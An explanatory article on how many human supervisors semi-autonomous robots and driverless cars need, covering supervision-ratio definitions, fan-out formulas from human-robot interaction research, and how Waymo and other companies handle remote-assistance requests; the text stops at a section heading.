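# How many human supervisors semi-autonomous robots need

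## What does a supervision ratio measure?

A semi-autonomous robot does most of its work without a person at the controls but depends on people for the rest. Examples include warehouse carts, driverless haul trucks in mines, delivery drones and driverless taxis. People set their tasks, answer their requests for help and retrieve them when they break down. The usual measure of how many robots people can support in this way is the supervision ratio, the number of machines per supervisor on duty. A ratio of 40 to 1 means forty machines per supervisor, though some authors write it as 1:40.

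A supervision ratio matters because a robot that needs a full-time supervisor saves no labour, and a supervisor with too many robots may reach one in trouble too late. The ratio is easy to misread. Two companies with identical fleets can accurately publish very different ratios if they define "supervision" differently or count different people and machines.

### Supervisory control

Engineers call the underlying arrangement supervisory control. A person sets goals, monitors progress and steps in when necessary, while the machine does the moment-to-moment work. *Telerobotics* (Niemeyer, Preusche and colleagues, 2016) traces the idea to Ferrell and Sheridan, who proposed it in 1967 by analogy with managing staff. A manager gives an employee a task and gets a summary back, without controlling each movement the employee makes.

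People originally began supervising robots, rather than steering them, to cope with delay. Someone who steers a distant robot arm by joystick, and sees each movement several seconds late, has to nudge the arm, stop, wait for the picture and nudge again. If a computer beside the arm does the sensing and correcting, the delay affects only the person's orders. Niemeyer and colleagues note that the Mars rovers work this way. A signal takes minutes to arrive, so the operator sets the goal of a movement and the rover uses its own sensors to reach it. Direct control, in which the person commands every movement, is at the opposite end of the range, and real systems often combine elements of both.

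Sheridan, in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, lists what passes between the two sides. The person sends goals, plans, constraints and suggestions. The machine sends back reports of what it has done and where it has run into difficulty, with raw sensor data if the person wants to look. He adds that one command station can supervise many such machines, and this is what makes a ratio above 1 to 1 conceivable in the first place. Someone who is steering has no attention left for a second robot, whereas someone who sets a new goal every ten minutes has a good deal. (The largest number of robots one person can run before some must wait or perform badly is called the fan-out.)

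Sheridan's *Automation* divides supervision into planning, programming the machine, monitoring it, diagnosing problems, intervening and learning from experience. In a small laboratory, one person may do all of this, but a company with hundreds of vehicles can divide the work among different people, and then it is no longer obvious who the supervisor is.

### Four jobs under one name

The term "supervision" covers at least four jobs. Continuous monitoring means watching a machine whether or not anything is wrong. Remote assistance means answering a query from the machine or suggesting an action from a distance, while the machine still controls its own movement. Remote driving means controlling that movement directly from a distance. Physical recovery means going to the machine and freeing, repairing or towing it.

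A person can be available to help a robot without watching it. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions* (2021), the standard that defines the "levels" of driving automation, gives the example of a person who notices a telephone ringing without having monitored it. Remote assistants likewise do not have to monitor a vehicle before it needs help. In one of the standard's examples, a vehicle meets unannounced roadworks and a person gives it a new path around them. In another, a vehicle stops for an object that seems too big to drive over, and a person looks through its cameras, sees an empty bag and tells it to proceed.

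Companies and researchers do not use these terms consistently. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles in Public Road Traffic* (Shi, Wolf et al., 2026) reviews how the terms are used and proposes a test for telling assistance from driving. Driving software senses the surroundings, plans a movement and then acts on the steering, throttle and brakes. Under this test, a person is assisting if their input enters at the sensing or planning stage, and driving if it goes straight to the controls. The classification does not depend on the equipment the person uses. For example, a person might turn a steering wheel to indicate that a dark patch on the road is only a shadow, and this counts as assistance as long as the software treats it as information about the patch.

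Definitions disagree about monitoring. *Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles (2022)* lists it as a separate form of remote work, with very limited means of intervening. Shi and colleagues treat it as part of assistance and driving, because people can only watch effectively if they know what they are watching for. That may be right about human attention, but it doesn't help much in working out how many supervisors are needed, since an hour spent watching one vehicle can't be spent on others. In one of their examples, an assistant sends a vehicle into an area that its software would have refused to enter. The software may then no longer avoid collisions reliably, so the assistant has to keep watching until the vehicle is through. During that time the ratio is 1 to 1, regardless of the planned ratio.

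The tasks that count as remote assistance also vary. BSI (2023), the British standards body, excludes driving and immediate safety-critical intervention but includes support for passengers and other road users. An assistant who spends ten minutes calming a passenger is unavailable to the rest of the fleet during that time. Remote assistance is partly intended to avoid physical recovery. AutoVision News, in *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving*, points to the cost and delay of sending somebody out to a vehicle that cannot proceed on its own.

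The ratio depends on what the supervisors do. Suppose a company has 100 delivery vehicles working in a city. If supervisors must watch every vehicle constantly, the company needs one person for every five vehicles, or 20 people. If they only step in when a vehicle needs help, it needs somewhat more people than the workload requires, so that vehicles rarely wait.

| Job | What each vehicle needs | Work per hour, 100 vehicles | People on duty | Ratio |
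|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous monitoring | A fifth of one person's attention, always | 20 person-hours | 20 | 5 to 1 |
| Remote assistance | A 3-minute answer every 2 hours | 150 minutes | 4 | 25 to 1 |
| Remote driving | 12 minutes every 20 hours | 60 minutes | 2 | 50 to 1 |
| Physical recovery | A 90-minute visit every 250 hours | 36 minutes | 1 | 100 to 1 |

All four ratios are correct. The remote-driving ratio describes the rota, but during the twelve minutes one person drives one vehicle. Without continuous monitoring, the company has seven people on duty across the other three jobs, a ratio of about 14 to 1.

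A single line of the table also means little on its own. Suppose the company stops remote driving because it distrusts the mobile network. Technicians must then handle the five cases an hour that remote drivers used to resolve, which raises their workload from 36 minutes an hour to 486. The company now needs at least nine technicians instead of one, and its staff on duty grow from seven to thirteen, but it can still advertise 25 to 1 for remote assistance.

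The word "supervise" can also mislead. SAE International uses it only for a driver who oversees a driver-assistance feature such as adaptive cruise control, and holds that highly automated vehicles need no supervision by their users. Under that definition, a company can say that nobody supervises its vehicles even if remote assistants answer the vehicles' requests.

### Counting people and machines

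Once the job is defined, the number of people can still mean those on duty at a given moment, everyone employed to do that job, or everyone who keeps the fleet running.

The first two differ because people work in shifts. A week has 168 hours and a full-time employee works about 40 of them, so staffing one seat round the clock takes 168/40 = 4.2 workers, before allowing for leave and sickness. If absences take up, say, 15 per cent of working time, the number rises to 4.2/0.85, or about 4.9. Staffing the delivery company's original seven seats day and night therefore takes about 35 employees. Covering breaks away from the screen would take a few more.

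Besides these 35 people, the company needs staff who never answer a robot's request. SAE International's list of fleet operations includes preparing, dispatching and repairing vehicles, authorising trips, responding to customers and breakdowns, and dealing with the police and emergency services. If the company employs another 45 people for such work, it has 80 staff for 100 working vehicles, or 1.25 vehicles per employee.

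The number of supervisors on duty shows how thinly they spread their attention, which affects safety and waiting times. The number on the payroll shows how much labour supervision requires. Estimating how much labour the robots save requires a full count of staff for both the robots and the human alternative. By the same arithmetic, keeping 100 ordinary vans on the road round the clock would take about 490 drivers, including cover for absences, plus mechanics and dispatchers. Comparing seven supervisors on duty with 490 drivers on the payroll would overstate the ratio of drivers to supervisors several times over.

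The ratio also depends on which machines are counted. Suppose the company owns 130 vehicles, of which 30 are charging or in the workshop at any time. Of the 100 in service, 60 are moving and 40 are parked awaiting orders. With four remote assistants on duty, the ratio is 32.5 to 1 by vehicles owned, 25 to 1 by vehicles in service and 15 to 1 by vehicles in motion. A company will probably quote the ratio by vehicles owned in a press release. Counting only the vehicles at work is better for judging whether four people are enough, since a charging vehicle rarely needs remote help.

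The company's ratio is 130 to 1 under the most generous choices (130 vehicles owned, one recovery technician on duty) and about one vehicle per employee under the strictest. A ratio given without specifying the job, people and machines it refers to could be almost anything in between.

### Controlled and open environments

How often a machine needs help depends heavily on where it works. Sheridan argued for keeping people involved in space operations partly because many tasks there are too unpredictable for a preprogrammed machine, and others occur only once, so a special device would be too expensive and too heavy.

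In a controlled, or structured, environment, the operator can know most of what matters before the machine sets off: the layout, who may enter, what objects will turn up, the weather and the rules everyone else will follow. In an open, or unstructured, environment, the machine has to determine some of this as it operates. SAE International gives the airport shuttle as an example near the controlled extreme. Such shuttles run on a fixed course behind barriers, sheltered from weather and outside events, and have operated without drivers for decades. Open roads with mixed traffic and bad weather are much more technically demanding.

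In *Robotic Supervised Autonomy*, Li (2019) described autonomy for repetitive tasks in fixed, simple surroundings as generally considered a solved problem, and autonomy in the changing real world as extremely hard. The second claim is now dated, because driverless taxis have since carried paying passengers through ordinary city traffic, though remote staff still support them.

Most workplaces are neither fully structured nor fully unstructured. The operators of an open-pit mine can keep strangers out and set the traffic rules, but the layout changes as digging proceeds, and the site is exposed to rain. A hospital corridor has a fixed plan and no weather, but anyone may step out of a doorway. A collapsed building has hardly any traffic, but nobody knows its layout. Asking what is unknown about a site is therefore more useful than asking whether it is structured. Operators can also remove some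 of these unknowns, for instance by putting up a fence or using boxes of one standard size.

A machine's operating domain is the set of conditions, including places, weather and speeds, in which it is approved to work on its own. (Vehicle standards call this the "operational design domain".) SAE International gives the example of a vehicle that may operate only within one military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. All the conditions must hold at once, so driving on the base at night is outside the domain. A brief lapse in one condition does not necessarily count as leaving the domain. For example, a system that requires visible lane markings may get past a short faded stretch by using its map or following the car ahead.

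An operating domain may reflect what the software can do, but SAE International notes that it can also reflect business considerations such as revenue and risk. The choice of domain affects the ratio. A company that takes its vehicles off the road whenever it snows will tend to need fewer assistants per working vehicle than a competitor that keeps them running, even if both use the same software.

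When a machine reaches the limits of the conditions it was designed for, or a part fails, it needs a safe stop to fall back on. The vehicle standards call this a "minimal risk condition", a stable halt that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. Depending on what has gone wrong, the vehicle may stop in its lane, pull off the road or drive itself back to the depot. According to AVSC (2023), an industry consortium on the safety of automated vehicles, a vehicle that meets conditions beyond its design comes to a safe stop and can then request remote assistance.

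High ratios depend on vehicles being able to reach a safe state without help. At what SAE International calls Level 3, the system may hand the driving back to a person with only several seconds' notice, so every vehicle needs someone ready to take over. At Level 4, the system must be able to reach a safe stop by itself, and its request can then wait in a queue while the supervisor deals with another vehicle. However, a car that waits in its lane holds up the traffic behind it, possibly including an ambulance. A waiting drone has to hover on a draining battery or find somewhere to land, which limits how long its supervisor has to answer.

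## How many robots can one person supervise, and how does an unpredictable environment change the number?

If robots can stop safely and wait for help, the number one person can supervise depends mainly on how long each robot works before it needs attention and how long the person takes to deal with it. A supervisor who spends one minute in every hour on each robot can look after about sixty of them. If each robot needs two minutes in every twelve, the supervisor can manage only six. Unpredictable surroundings tend to make robots need help sooner and make each problem take longer to solve, so the number can fall quickly.

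### The fan-out formula

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derived a formula for fan-out by considering how a robot performs when nobody attends to it. In their example, a very simple robot crosses a field of rocks and trees. The user gives it a compass direction, and it drives until it meets an obstacle, then stops. On average, the longer the user leaves it alone, the less progress it makes towards its target. The user decides how little progress is acceptable, and neglect time is how long the robot takes to drop to that level. Interaction time is how long the user then needs to get it working properly again.

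The share of a person's time that one robot takes up is therefore:

attention demand = interaction time / (interaction time + neglect time)

A car has almost no neglect time, because the driver can hardly look away, so its attention demand is close to 1. A robot that works for 10 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of help has an attention demand of 2/12, or one sixth. Six such robots take up all of a person's time. Fan-out is 1 divided by attention demand, which simplifies to:

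fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

The division gives the number of other robots a person can serve while one robot works alone, and the 1 is that robot.

This version assumes the robots are all alike and work independently. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) extends it to mixed teams, counting a team as feasible only if each robot's neglect time is long enough for the person to deal with the rest of the team. For example, a robot that needs attention every minute cannot share a supervisor with one whose problems take two minutes to solve, even if the team's average neglect time seems long enough.

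Neglect time turned out to be hard to measure, so Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, replaced it with activity time. This is how long a robot makes progress after a command, whether or not the person is still watching it. Their formula is:

fan-out = activity time / interaction time

The two versions are connected by the overlap, the fraction of the interaction time during which the robot keeps working:

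activity time = overlap × interaction time + neglect time

A car moves while its driver steers it, so the overlap is 1 and both formulas give the same fan-out. A factory robot stands idle while a technician sets it up, so the overlap is 0 and the activity-time formula gives a fan-out one lower than the original formula does. It is lower only because the activity-time formula leaves out the robot being helped. If the six robots above stop working whenever they receive help, the supervisor is always helping one while the other five work. The activity-time formula counts those five, while the original formula counts all six.

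### Adding wait time

Both formulas assume that the person turns to a robot as soon as it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell dropped this assumption in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008), because a delay can result in a lost aircraft or a ruined mission.

They identified three reasons why a robot waits. The supervisor may be working out what to do about it, may be busy with another robot, or may not have noticed that it needs anything. Cummings and Mitchell treat the time spent working out a solution as part of the interaction time. They add the other two delays together as wait time, and their formula becomes:

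fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + wait time) + 1

This formula treats waiting as time the supervisor has used. That is reasonable when the supervisor has failed to notice a problem, since he or she could have been solving it. It is harder to justify when a robot waits in a queue, because the supervisor is busy with another robot and the formula already counts those minutes as interaction time. The result is therefore conservative, and better suited to machines that must not wait than to machines that can. Cummings and Mitchell offer it as an upper limit, not a forecast of how many vehicles a person could control.

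Another difficulty is that wait time depends on the number of robots. Queues are longer with forty aircraft than with four, so putting a wait time measured with four into the formula won't reliably show whether one person could manage forty.

### The same robot in two places

Suppose a company uses the same model of delivery robot inside a warehouse and on busy city pavements. The times below are invented to illustrate the formula.

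| | Warehouse | City pavement |
|---|---|---|
| Neglect time | 60 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Interaction time | 1 minute | 2 minutes |
| Fan-out without waiting | 61 | 6 |
| Wait time | 0.5 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Fan-out with waiting | 41 | 3.5 |

Most of the fall from 61 to 6 comes from the shorter neglect time. Fan-out would be 11 if the robots needed help every 10 minutes but each case still took one minute, and 31 if they still ran for an hour but each case took two minutes. A fan-out of 3.5 means the supervisor can run three robots with a little time to spare.

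A wait of only thirty seconds lowers the warehouse fan-out by twenty robots because the interactions there are so short. A two-minute wait, as on the pavement, would lower it from 61 to 21. A very high supervision ratio therefore requires prompt responses as well as capable robots.

Even the figures without waiting are too high for a normal shift, because the supervisor would be busy every minute. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which operators performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. At that limit, one person could supervise 42 robots in the warehouse or 4 on the pavement.

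### What unpredictability does

Robots need help more often when they meet more things they cannot handle. In the field of rocks and trees that Olsen and Goodrich describe, neglect time depends on how close together the obstacles are. It stays the same in a much larger field with the same density of obstacles, so a big site is not necessarily a difficult one. Olsen and Goodrich expect moving vehicles, uneven ground and sensor errors to shorten neglect time just as extra obstacles do.

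Each problem also takes longer to understand in an unpredictable environment. Olsen and Goodrich divide an interaction into choosing a robot to help, understanding its situation, planning what it should do and giving the instruction. Clicking or steering is rarely the main part. In a warehouse where most stops have the same few causes, a supervisor may recognise the problem at a glance. On a pavement, a stationary robot might have met a crowd, a parked van or a child who wants to play with it, and its front camera may not show what is beside or behind it. Olsen and Goodrich suspect that the effort of understanding a new situation limits fan-out more than anything else, however capable the robots are.

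Cases also vary more in length, which matters even if the average stays the same. If six pavement robots ask for help in strict rotation, one every two minutes, and each case takes exactly two minutes, no robot waits. If one case then takes six minutes, each of the other five robots gets help four minutes late, and together they lose twenty minutes. A case that ends a minute early does not make up for this, because no other robot needs help yet. The fan-out formula uses only averages, so it does not account for this imbalance.

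Finally, the supervisor may have less time to respond, as with a drone that has to hover while it waits. The fan-out formula doesn't account for deadlines. If the supervisor must start on each request within one minute and each takes two minutes to handle, even two robots are too many when they send requests at about the same time. A later section takes up the queueing questions of how often this happens and how much it helps to share requests among several supervisors.

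These effects reinforce one another because robots that request help more often and need it for longer are more likely to request it while the supervisor is already busy.

### Measuring complexity

To test how surroundings affect neglect time, researchers need to quantify the surroundings. *Towards Developing Effective Human-Robot Systems* (Crandall, 2003), a thesis that Goodrich supervised, does this for robots navigating mazes by combining branching (how often the robot has to choose a direction) with clutter (the obstacles along the way).

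Crandall's software estimated branching and clutter from the robot's own data as it moved. For branching, it used a ring of sonar sensors to count the open directions around the robot. A straight corridor has two open directions, forward and back, and scores 0. A T-junction scores 0.5 and a crossroads scores 1. The software averaged these scores over roughly the last 25 to 30 seconds of travel, giving more weight to recent positions. For clutter, it measured how erratically the robot turned, how much its speed changed and how much its sonar readings jumped. It then added branching to 0.71 times clutter, a weighting that made the two count about equally, and capped the total at 1. Of two example mazes Crandall gives, the more intricate scored 0.373 and the simpler 0.216.

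This score measures complexity, which is not quite the same as unpredictability. An intricate maze can be predictable to someone with a map. The score also depends a little on how the robot moves, and it leaves out people, weather and anything else that changes. Still, it let Crandall and Goodrich compare robots in surroundings of roughly equal difficulty, which few other researchers had tried to do.

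Crandall and colleagues also report the main study, in which 40 students guided simulated robots through 20 mazes. The students used three kinds of control: steering with a joystick while the robot avoided obstacles, telling the robot what to do at the next junction, and laying out a series of points on a map for the robot to follow.

The experimenters measured how a robot performed after different periods of neglect. When participants finished with one robot, the software locked them out of controlling it for a random period, between 5 and 60 seconds depending on the kind of control. Meanwhile, they looked after a second robot or did two-digit sums. The software recorded how fast each robot was approaching its goal, as a fraction of the fastest possible approach. Data from 120 ten-minute sessions produced curves showing how quickly performance fell during neglect and how quickly it recovered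 once the participant returned.

At a complexity of 0.35, robots following a series of points still performed at about 40 per cent of capacity after 30 seconds of neglect, while robots under joystick or junction-by-junction control had stopped or nearly stopped making progress. Crandall and colleagues also calculated how much attention a robot needed to average about 30 per cent of capacity, a low standard. At complexities of both 0.3 and 0.5, joystick control took almost all of the person's time, and junction-by-junction control took much more time than directing the robot through a series of points.

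The advantage of the most independent robots shrank outside the simulator. Eight students repeated the test with a real robot in a condemned building, with boxes as obstacles and Tetris as the distraction. The robot still tolerated neglect better when it followed a series of points. But its peak performance was now higher under junction-by-junction control, partly because it could not always determine its exact location and so misplaced the points on its map.

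Another comparison in Crandall's thesis suggests that a robot needs more of a person's attention, and performs worse, in a real building than in a simulator. People drove a robot with some automatic help in avoiding obstacles, and did sums whenever they could. In the simulator, seven people had 72 per cent of their time free, and the robot achieved 93 per cent of its possible performance. In a real building, four people had 57 per cent of their time free, and the robot achieved 85 per cent. These groups are far too small to give a reliable conversion factor, but most published fan-out figures come from simulations, and the difference is a reason to expect lower figures in the field.

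### Racing robots through mazes

Olsen and Wood's races show more directly how obstacles affect fan-out. Eight people competed to find ten targets in a simulated maze. Olsen and Wood offered cash prizes because some people they had earlier paid individually had taken the money without really trying. Each competitor had 18 robots, more than anyone could use, and the software measured fan-out as the average number moving at any time.

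The competitors used three types of robot. The simple type drove straight towards its goal and stopped at the first obstacle. The bouncing type could get around small obstacles. The planning type could sense a short distance ahead and find a route through the area it sensed. All three had the same controls. In the first set of 64 runs, obstacles filled 35 per cent of the maze, and in the second they filled 22 per cent.

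| Robot | Fan-out, 35% obstacles | Fan-out, 22% obstacles | Activity time, 35% | Activity time, 22% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1.46 | 1.84 | 4.36 | 4.99 |
| Bouncing | 2.94 | 3.36 | 7.82 | 11.36 |
| Planning | 5.11 | 9.09 | 14.42 | 24.18 |

Increasing the maze's obstacles from 22 to 35 per cent cut the fan-out (the number of robots one person can supervise) of the best robots, those that planned, by 44 per cent, but cut the fan-out of simple robots by only 21 per cent. Simple robots stop so often even in the easier maze that their neglect time (how long they can work unattended) is already short. It is therefore especially risky to apply a supervision ratio measured with good robots in easy surroundings to a harder environment.

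Olsen and Wood could not measure interaction time directly, since most of it consists of thinking, so they estimated it by dividing activity time by fan-out. They argued that if the formula is right, the estimates should be about the same for all three robots, because the controls were the same. In the first set of races the estimates were 3.06, 2.77 and 2.88. The differences were not statistically significant in either set.

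In the races, people issued commands at about the same pace whichever robot they had, and this pace limited how many robots they could keep moving. The races do not independently show that the fan-out formula is correct, because the average number of robots moving at once must equal the number of commands times the average activity time, divided by the length of the race. Dividing activity time by fan-out therefore just gives the average interval between commands.

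The same figures suggest that denser obstacles in these mazes lowered fan-out almost entirely by making robots stop sooner, since the interval between commands hardly changed. But the obstacles were all of the same familiar kind. A street produces new kinds of problems as well as more of them, so the interaction time would probably rise there too.

Two further competitions showed limits of the formula. In one, Olsen and Wood gave people a smaller display, so that they had to scroll around the maze. The calculated interaction effort rose by 46 per cent for simple robots but by only about 25 per cent for the others. Fan-out for the simple robots was barely above 1, so people were practically driving a single robot, which is a different activity from supervising several. In the other competition, Olsen and Wood varied the robots' speed. As the bouncing robots slowed down, fan-out rose from 1.62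 to 4.44, and the effort per interaction rose from 2.53 to 3.51. Olsen and Wood attribute the increase in effort to the extra work of monitoring more robots and switching between them. If they are right, interaction time depends on the number of robots, so one cannot measure it with two robots and use that figure to predict what happens with twenty.

### Unexpected events and unnoticed problems

Cummings and Mitchell tested a different kind of difficulty, changes the original plan had not allowed for. Twelve people, most with military or flying experience, each supervised four simulated aircraft on a mission to attack air defences. The aircraft followed planned routes by themselves, while the operators rerouted them when targets or threats changed and gave the commands to arm and fire. Each person completed a 30-minute session with seven events that required replanning and another with thirteen.

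The participants were split into four groups of three, and each group got a different amount of help from the software. One group had a table of times and targets, another had the same information as a timeline, and a third had a timeline with recommendations for avoiding busy periods. For the last group, the software armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds.

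Problems that nobody had noticed caused the longest delays, averaging 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds of queueing and 82 seconds while an operator worked out and communicated a solution. Unnoticed problems made up 63 per cent of all waiting in the easier session and 72 per cent in the harder one. Queues and unnoticed problems both caused significantly more delay when there were more unexpected events.

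In the harder session, the group that received software recommendations lost more time to queues than the group with a plain timeline. Cummings and Mitchell found that the people given recommendations were so preoccupied with fixing busy periods predicted for later that they missed what was happening at the time.

Including the waits reduced the calculated fan-out in the harder session by between 36 and 67 per cent, depending on the kind of software help. The smallest reduction was in the group whose software fired automatically. Everybody supervised four aircraft, so Cummings and Mitchell did not measure how performance changed as aircraft were added. With three people in each group, the differences between groups are also uncertain, as they acknowledge. The safest conclusion is that leaving unnoticed problems out of the calculation can make fan-out much too high, though the exact percentages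 may not apply elsewhere.

### Does the formula predict too many robots or too few?

Two theses reach apparently opposite conclusions about fan-out. *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* (Mau, Carnegie Mellon University, 2007) found that the maximum team size is always at least as large as fan-out. *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (Perkins, University of West Florida, 2025) found that the established fan-out models predict too many robots. The theses disagree mostly because they make different assumptions about the supervisor and about waiting.

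Mau argues that robots rarely all need the same amount of help at regular intervals, and that a good schedule can exploit this variation. Mau and Dolan's earlier simulations, in *Scheduling to Minimize Downtime in Human-Multirobot Supervisory Control*, show how. A simulated supervisor had 25 robots, each with a neglect time of 180 units, and helped them either in the order they asked or by a rule that generally put short cases first. Mau and Dolan counted how many robots received help within 180 units and compared this number with neglect time divided by average interaction time.

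| Average length of short, medium and long cases | Neglect time / interaction time | First come, first served | Short cases first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 25, 45 | 7.2 | 6.6 | 11.1 |
| 5, 45, 85 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 8.4 |
| 5, 85, 165 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 6.5 |

Putting short cases first helped many more robots than predicted from the averages, but it put robots with long cases at a disadvantage. Suppose all 25 robots in the first row asked for help at once and eight had short cases. The supervisor could help those eight in 40 units and then five with medium cases in another 125, for a total of thirteen robots. No robot with a long case would receive help. Mau and Dolan acknowledge that long cases may wait a very long time. When the supervisor took robots in order, the number helped was slightly lower than the prediction in every row.

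The simulations also don't test a real person. Mau and Dolan assume that each robot knows accurately how long its problem will take to fix, that all problems are equally important and that the supervisor follows the recommended order. The simulated supervisor never overlooks a request or needs time to remember what a robot was doing. Accurate time estimates are realistic for routine stops in a warehouse, where a company may know from thousands of past cases how long a jammed wheel takes to clear. They are much less realistic on a street, where estimating how long a problem will take often requires solving most of it first.

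Perkins studied what people do with the robots' free time. Neglect time depends on both how long the robot can work alone and how long the person chooses to leave it alone. Perkins separates these two factors, which older models combine into one quantity. The robot's ability sets an upper limit, called potential fan-out, and the actual fan-out depends on how well the person's attention matches that ability. In three experiments, this model predicted measured fan-out significantly better than the older ones.

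The pavement robots, for example, can run for 10 minutes and then need 2 minutes of help, so their potential fan-out is 6. If a nervous supervisor checks each one after 5 minutes and spends 2 minutes on it, the fan-out is only 3.5. If an overconfident supervisor returns after 15 minutes, every robot stands idle for 5 minutes in each round. Either way, fewer robots do useful work than the formula predicts, although nothing is wrong with the robots.

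Olsen and Wood had encountered the same problem two decades earlier. They first measured neglect time by placing a robot at a random spot, giving it a random goal and timing it until it got stuck. This consistently overestimated neglect time. In practice, users redirected a robot early when they saw it heading for a dead end, or gave it short, easy goals because they did not trust it with longer ones. This was one reason they switched to measuring activity time.

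People can also do better than a model predicts. Crandall and colleagues measured how 13 people handled individual robots, used the results to predict how long a team of three robots would take to collect nine targets, and then tested a second group of 24 people. The predictions were mostly close, but in the most complex mazes, teams made up mainly or wholly of robots that needed instructions at every junction finished much faster than predicted. The operators had spread the robots around the maze, waited for a target to appear near one of them and ignored the rest. The model assumed that each robot had a separate job, but any robot could collect any target. Fan-out may therefore underestimate how many robots one person can supervise when the robots can take over one another's work.

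The evidence from real people supports treating fan-out as an upper limit if each robot has its own work to do and waiting is harmful. A supervisor can exceed that limit if waiting does little harm, short cases can go first and long ones can be put off. These conditions are much easier to meet in a controlled environment, so the formula's overestimate is probably largest where robots need the most help.

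These calculations apply to robots that receive help one at a time. A person who gives one order to a whole group can supervise far more robots. Perkins found group control necessary for very large teams, but it made individual robots harder to observe and direct.

### Why the largest number may not be the best

The number of robots assigned to a supervisor can rise without any more work getting done. If the pavement robots do no work while they wait or receive help, six robots that never wait each work for 10 minutes out of every 12, so on average five are working. The company could assign eight robots if it let each of them wait 4 minutes for help. Each would then work for 10 minutes out of every 16, and the average number working would still be five. The company could advertise a better supervision ratio, but it would have paid for two more robots without getting more work done.

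Allowing robots to wait raises the number of robots in this calculation but lowers it in Cummings and Mitchell's formula. Both results are reasonable, but they apply to different situations. A supervisor can have a longer queue if waiting robots only lose time, but should have fewer robots if they are in danger while they wait.

A company can also raise fan-out by accepting worse performance from its robots or by slowing them down. Neglect time ends when performance drops below an acceptable level, so lowering that level makes it longer. Slower robots also have longer neglect times because they take longer to reach the next obstacle. When Olsen and Wood ran bouncing robots at their lowest speed, people kept 4.44 of them moving on average, compared with 1.62 at five times the speed. But by a rough measure, the fast robots covered more ground: speed multiplied by the number moving was about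 24 for them and 13 for the slow ones.

Sometimes an extra robot would not help, even if the supervisor had plenty of time for it. In Olsen and Wood's early trials, all the robots started in one corner of the maze and got in each other's way, so people could use only a few. Fan-out also fell towards the end of a search, when few targets remained.

Olsen and Goodrich's more direct way to find the best number of robots is to run the same task with different numbers and see where the results stop improving. This takes many trials, because people and tasks vary, but it measures the work done. It also shows whether additional robots just stand idle or slow the whole team by needing attention. The best number may be below that point if the robots are expensive or their delays inconvenience other people, and somewhat above it if the supervisor's time costs far more than a few idle robots.

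## How many supervisors do driverless cars on public roads need?

Companies that run driverless taxis have reported having from 3 to about 43 cars for each remote assistant on duty. Readers can't judge from these ratios alone how independent the cars are, because they would also need to know how often the cars request help and how long each request takes. The companies rarely publish either figure.

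Much of the available detail comes from replies to United States Senator Edward Markey, who sent questions about remote staff to seven developers of automated vehicles in February 2026. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) is the reply from Aurora, which runs driverless lorries. May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox also replied by letter.

### From a request to an answer

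Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, has described the process most fully. The driving software usually sends a request to a remote assistant when it encounters something ambiguous. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a construction site where the cones stand in an unusual pattern. The software sends a question, such as which lane the cones close. According to Waymo's letter to Markey, the software sometimes sends a request as an extra check even when it could confidently proceed. Other requests have little to do with driving, such as checking whether a passenger is still in the car or whether the cabin is clean.

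A dispatch system then passes the request to an available assistant who is certified for that type of question. Waymo's assistants work as a pool and aren't assigned particular cars, so an assistant may never have seen a particular car before it requests help. A ratio of 43 to 1 therefore means that there is one assistant for every 43 cars, not that each assistant watches 43 cars.

The assistant sees live video from the car's outside cameras and a three-dimensional picture of what the software has detected, and can rewind the video to see how the situation arose. Meanwhile, the software stays in control and keeps reassessing the scene. Waymo wrote to Markey that the software resolves the vast majority of requests before an assistant answers.

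To influence the route, assistants can state a fact (the left lane is closed), tell the car to use a particular lane, or draw a path for it to consider. In one of Waymo's examples, a car meets a truck on a blocked, narrow street, and the assistant's guidance helps the car make room by using a private driveway, which Waymo's cars normally avoid. In Motional's system, the car stops and sends its own plan with the request, and the assistant either approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes in a row to get past a crowded pick-up area.

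The software then checks the advice against what the car's sensors detect. In a case that Waymo described to Markey, a car waited to take a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. Once the road was clear, the car backed up to make space. The assistant then proposed that it rejoin the road, and it did.

With this check, the software can detect a cyclist in the suggested path even if the assistant missed the cyclist. It is less likely to catch a wrong answer to a question it could not settle itself. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus after an assistant gave it incorrect information, a case discussed in a later section.

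Waymo says its assistants answer a car's request in "a matter of seconds" on average, then return to the pool. If the car still cannot continue, someone has to fetch it. Waymo tells riders that a roadside team will reach a stranded car within a few minutes and drive the riders to their destination. If nobody answers a request from one of Aurora's lorries, the lorry carries out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway.

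Some cases take much longer than a few seconds. Waymo has a separate Event Response Team, made up of its most experienced assistants, for collisions, towing and dealings with the police. *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (Axios, 2026) describes one such case, in which a police officer needed to move a Waymo car during a shooting. The officer got in after about 30 seconds, then spent nearly another minute switching the car to manual driving while in communication with Waymo. The episode lasted just under three minutes.

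Problems with passengers can take even longer to resolve. The Los Angeles Times article *Sleeping robotaxi riders are triggering 911 calls and straining first responders* (2026) described a man who fell asleep on a six-minute trip. A remote assistant tried repeatedly to wake him through the car's speakers and finally called the emergency services, who reached him nearly an hour after the trip had ended. Austin recorded 99 such calls in Waymo's first nine months there, about one every three days. Calls this rare add little to the average workload, but better driving software will not eliminate them, because they arise when there is no driver to shake the passenger awake.

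### When a remote worker moves the car

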